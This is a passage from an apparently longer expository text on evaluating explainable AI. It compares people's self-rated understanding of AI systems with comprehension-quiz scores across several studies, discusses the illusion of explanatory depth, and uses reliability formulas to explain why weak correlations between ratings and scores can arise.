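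The satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues asks about the explanation instead of the system. Shymanski et al. note that its developers calculated a content validity ratio for nine questions. This standard check asks experts whether each question is essential to the scale:

ratio = (number who say "essential" − half the experts) / (half the experts)

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the question essential and 0 if exactly half do. A high ratio shows that experts think a question belongs on the scale, but not that people who strongly agree with it know more than people who don't. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) also object in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the scale was not designed for people without training.

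*Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) tested a scale that comes closer to the contents of a quiz. People rate six statements from 1 to 6. Two are about whether they can see what information the system uses, two about whether they understand what it does with that information, and two about whether they can predict the result. One statement in the plain-language version is "I am aware of how the system reacts to a change in information." People who rate this statement are in effect judging whether they could answer a counterfactual question, but they don't have to answer one.

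Schrills and colleagues gave the scale to 317 users of Germany's Covid contact-tracing app and to 230 Spotify users who had just created a station from a song. Its internal consistency, which measures how closely people's answers to the six statements agree, was 0.93 and 0.91, respectively, out of a maximum of 1. Ratings also rose with trust in the system, as the researchers expected. But neither study included a quiz, and people can answer all six statements consistently while being wrong about how well they understand the system.

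The Spotify users also filled in the plain-language version, which is supposed to measure the same thing as the original, but the correlation between the two was only 0.52. People who generally enjoy technology tended to give higher ratings on the plain-language version (a correlation of 0.33), while the link was weaker and not significant on the original. Schrills and colleagues suggest that statements beginning with "I" led people to assess themselves more than the system. If so, a rating can depend on a person's general confidence with technology as well as on what they have learned about a particular system.

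### Empty explanations and useful ones

Shymanski et al. tested whether people's ratings differ between useful and empty explanations. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the ages at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. During ten practice cases, one group saw the best answers without explanations. A second group also got empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. A third group got useful explanations, which identified a factor and the direction of its effect. For example, one said that this person would live a long time and should therefore claim later to get higher monthly payments.

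Everyone then worked through ten test cases without explanations. People who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty ones and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The useful explanations were significantly better than the empty ones. Compared with no explanations, they significantly increased the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but the reduction in error fell just short of significance.

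Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. Shymanski et al. used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter, and concluded that the gap was less than half a point on a 7-point scale. A designer relying on this rating would have had no reason to replace the empty explanations.

However, two of the three statements that made up the rating asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. A separate set of statements asked whether the explanations had been helpful, for example in understanding the cases. The researchers found no difference between the groups on that set, but couldn't rule one out. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that enjoyment can't replace a quiz, but weaker evidence about the feeling of understanding.

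People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32 between rating and error. But participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer, before they filled in the survey, so those who earned large bonuses may have rated the explanations as helpful because they knew they had done well.

The same problem affects some of the evidence in favour of ratings. Silva and colleagues had 286 people answer questions about short texts with advice from a virtual agent, and those who rated the agent as more explainable tended to perform better. But these people had also seen the correct answer and their running score after each question, so the ratings in both experiments may partly reflect the scores people had seen.

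### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate their understanding, in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
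3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

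One cause that Chromik and colleagues list applies directly to factor questions. People who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. Someone who can list the three factors in the lender's formula may feel that she understands it, even if she doesn't know the weights. People also find it harder to judge whether they fully understand a mechanism than whether they know a fact, such as the capital of France. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause: people may mistake information they could easily look up or ask an AI for their own knowledge. A loan officer who can open the factor chart at any time could easily make this mistake.

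Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure for their study of SHAP values and loan requests. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | With a moderator (40 people) | Alone online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
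| After the prediction quiz | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their quiz results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Taking the test made almost no difference to ratings, although Shymanski et al. describe this result as a fall in ratings after a test. Ratings fell when people saw how many of the eight predictions they had got right, and the size of the fall depended on their score. In the moderated group, ratings also fell when people had to write an explanation. Writing one had little effect on ratings in the online group, who spent less time on it.

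Researchers can't assume that taking a quiz will make people rate their own understanding more realistically if those people don't see their marks, although ratings did fall after the quiz in the restaurant experiment. Once people have seen their marks, their ratings will probably agree better with their scores, but the ratings then add little to what the researcher already knows from the scores.

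The early ratings look too high. After about five minutes with the predictions and no explanation, online participants already rated themselves slightly above the level for understanding the factors' relative importance. But most of the quiz questions asked them to predict a borrower's risk by choosing one of five ranges, which is much harder. Someone could know which factors mattered most and still get most of the predictions wrong. The quiz had no questions about the factors, so it can't show how many of the people who chose 4 were mistaken.

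People don't always start out overconfident about AI. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) asked 130 people to rate how well they understood the preparation of drugs for hospital infusions, describe the process, and then rate their understanding again. Average ratings fell from 5.65 to 4.51 out of 7 among people who had read about human pharmacists, but only from 3.30 to 3.27 among those who had read about AI robots. The second group had not claimed to understand the robots well to begin with, so they had little reason to lower their ratings.

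### When ratings and scores rose together

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) found better agreement between self-reports and quiz scores in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*. They gave 147 people a rule for making fair decisions, such as whom to hire. Under this rule, if 40% of the applicants are women, 40% of the job offers must go to women. Participants answered nine questions about the rule and got 6.2 right on average. They then rated their confidence that they knew how to apply it. Participants with higher scores tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.39), even though no one had been told their score.

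Several features of the study may have helped self-ratings agree with quiz scores. The rule was short and in ordinary words, so people could see all of it and didn't have to infer any learned weights. They rated themselves just after applying the rule, and both the self-rating and the quiz were about applying it. The quiz was also fairly long for a single rule.

But in a second study that kept all these features, the same researchers found no relationship between self-ratings and quiz scores. This time, 349 people each received either the original rule or one of three more complicated ones. One of the new rules required qualified men and qualified women to miss out on job offers at the same rate.

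Other ways of checking people's understanding did agree with the quiz. People who correctly explained their rule in their own words averaged 83% on the quiz, while those whose explanations were only partly correct averaged 58%. People who said they had used only the rule they were given scored 58%, compared with 47% for those who said they had mixed it with their own ideas. Participants seem to have been better at reporting what they had done than at judging how well they had understood. A researcher who can't give a full quiz might therefore learn more by asking people how they reached their answers than by asking how confident they are.

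The new rules may have made self-assessment harder. Several participants couldn't see why a hiring rule would concern qualified people who were not hired. Someone who mistakes such a rule for a more familiar one may feel as confident as someone who reads it correctly. The analysis also pooled all four rules, which could have hidden a link among people who received the original one.

### How a short quiz can hide a link

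A weak correlation doesn't always mean that ratings and knowledge are unrelated, because chance affects both the quiz and the rating. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its results that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. Researchers often estimate it from internal consistency. If the chance errors in the two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of quiz × reliability of rating)

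If the true correlation is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.4 for the quiz and 0.6 for the rating, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.29. A researcher who saw that figure could easily dismiss the ratings, although the true correlation is about twice as large.

A longer quiz would reveal more of it. If a quiz has reliability r, a quiz with k times as many similar questions has reliability

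kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Using nine questions instead of three would raise the reliability in this example from 0.4 to about 0.67, and the observed correlation from 0.29 to 0.38. Small samples add further uncertainty. The correlation of 0.19 in van der Waa and colleagues' insulin experiment came from only 45 people, so its margin of error runs from about −0.1 to 0.46, which includes both zero and the 0.29 in the example.

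The formula can also help test whether differences in quiz reliability explain the conflicting results from Saha and colleagues. The quiz in their first study had a reliability of 0.71. The reliability of a single rating is hard to estimate, but if it was 0.6, the observed correlation of 0.39 implies a true correlation of about 0.6. In the second study, the quiz's reliability was only 0.38 until the researchers removed questions that fitted poorly with the rest. If nothing else had changed, the formula predicts an observed correlation of 0.39 × √(0.38/0.71), or about 0.29, even with those questions included. A study of 349 people would almost certainly have detected a correlation of that size. Lower quiz reliability is therefore not enough to explain why the link disappeared.

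Low reliability can partly explain weak correlations between individuals' ratings and scores, including the near-zero ones that Baer and colleagues found among people who were mostly guessing. It accounts less well for average ratings that are no higher for good explanations than for bad ones. Chance errors make averages less precise but don't pull two groups' averages together, so they can't explain why people were equally satisfied with empty and useful explanations of Social Security.

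Even with a true correlation of 0.6, self-ratings will often rank people wrongly. If ratings and understanding both follow bell curves, and we pick two people at random, the one with the higher rating will have the better understanding about 70% of the time. At an observed correlation of 0.29, the one with the higher rating will get the higher quiz score about 60% of the time. Self-ratings are therefore not accurate enough for a bank to decide which loan officers can work unsupervised.

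### What ratings are good for

Ratings are quick to collect. The Spotify users took about 43 seconds on average to complete the six-statement scale, while the online participants in the loan study took 3.3 minutes to make eight predictions. Ratings also need no answer key, so they may be the only practical choice for some systems. An outside researcher can ask listeners how well they understand Spotify's recommendations, but can't inspect the system to see how much weight it gives each song they have played.

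Ratings can also show where an explanation needs work. In *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent*, Bossert and Strech (2017) argue that researchers testing consent documents for medical research or treatment should also ask readers whether they feel they have understood, and which passages they found difficult. A feeling of understanding can't establish that participants adequately understand the important facts, which the ethical guidelines quoted in the paper require. But a wrong quiz answer doesn't necessarily show which sentence caused the mistake. Bossert and Strech also suggest asking how easy other people would find the text, especially if the test readers are better educated than its intended audience. A bank could test its refusal letters in the same way.

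In another experiment by Gong and colleagues, 130 people felt that they understood human pharmacists better than AI robots, and trusted them more. The difference in felt understanding accounted for about three fifths of the difference in trust, while scores on a three-question quiz accounted for none of it. The quiz result is weak evidence because both groups scored close to the one correct answer expected from guessing. Their scores mostly reflected luck, so they couldn't predict trust. But the result for felt understanding suggests that a hospital wanting to know why patients distrust a robot should ask how well they feel they understand it.

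This also makes it risky to use ratings as a target. In another experiment, a consent form explaining how the robots work raised people's average rating of their own understanding from 3.72 to 5.19 out of 7, and Gong and colleagues link this rise to greater trust. They did not test whether people learned anything from the form. They also suggest that hospitals could reassure patients that explanations are available, because this may create an illusion of understanding in people who never read one. A hospital that did this could raise ratings and trust without patients knowing any more than before, which would defeat the purpose of informed consent.

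Felt understanding may also affect whether people challenge a decision. An applicant who feels she doesn't understand why the bank refused her may not appeal, even if she could name the deciding factor. A false sense of understanding could also lead her to accept a decision she ought to question. In the first study by Saha and colleagues, people who disagreed with the fairness rule averaged 7.0 correct answers out of nine, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. The second study found the same pattern, but it was very weak. If people who understand a system less also object to it less, a bank can't assume from a lack of complaints that applicants understood.

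| | Self-rating | Factor quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Often under a minute per person, with little preparation | Usually several minutes per person, plus the work of writing and testing questions |
| Answer key | Not needed | Needed, and depends on what "important" means |
| Typical error | People report enjoyment, general confidence or their marks | People read the answer off a chart, guess, or rely on common sense |
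| Proper use | Finding confusing passages and studying trust or willingness to act | Checking what people know about the factors |

### A rating without a quiz

Some studies still rely on ratings alone. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven visual explanations of AI systems, including SHAP and LIME charts. Everyone saw each explanation with and without a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol on how to read it. The text raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5. Agreement rose for all seven, and the gain was about the same among the 75 people who passed every attention check.

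This is good evidence that the texts made people feel they understood more, which matters if people otherwise give up on such charts. But it doesn't show that they could name the most important factor more often or predict an output more accurately. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have improved understanding or only created an illusion of it, and recommend comprehension checks when the stakes are high.

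The texts also contained more than instructions for reading the charts. In the text about a system that inspects circuit boards, participants read that highlighting suspicious areas had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That is a reason to think well of the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works. The circuit-board text produced the largest rise in self-rated understanding of the seven.
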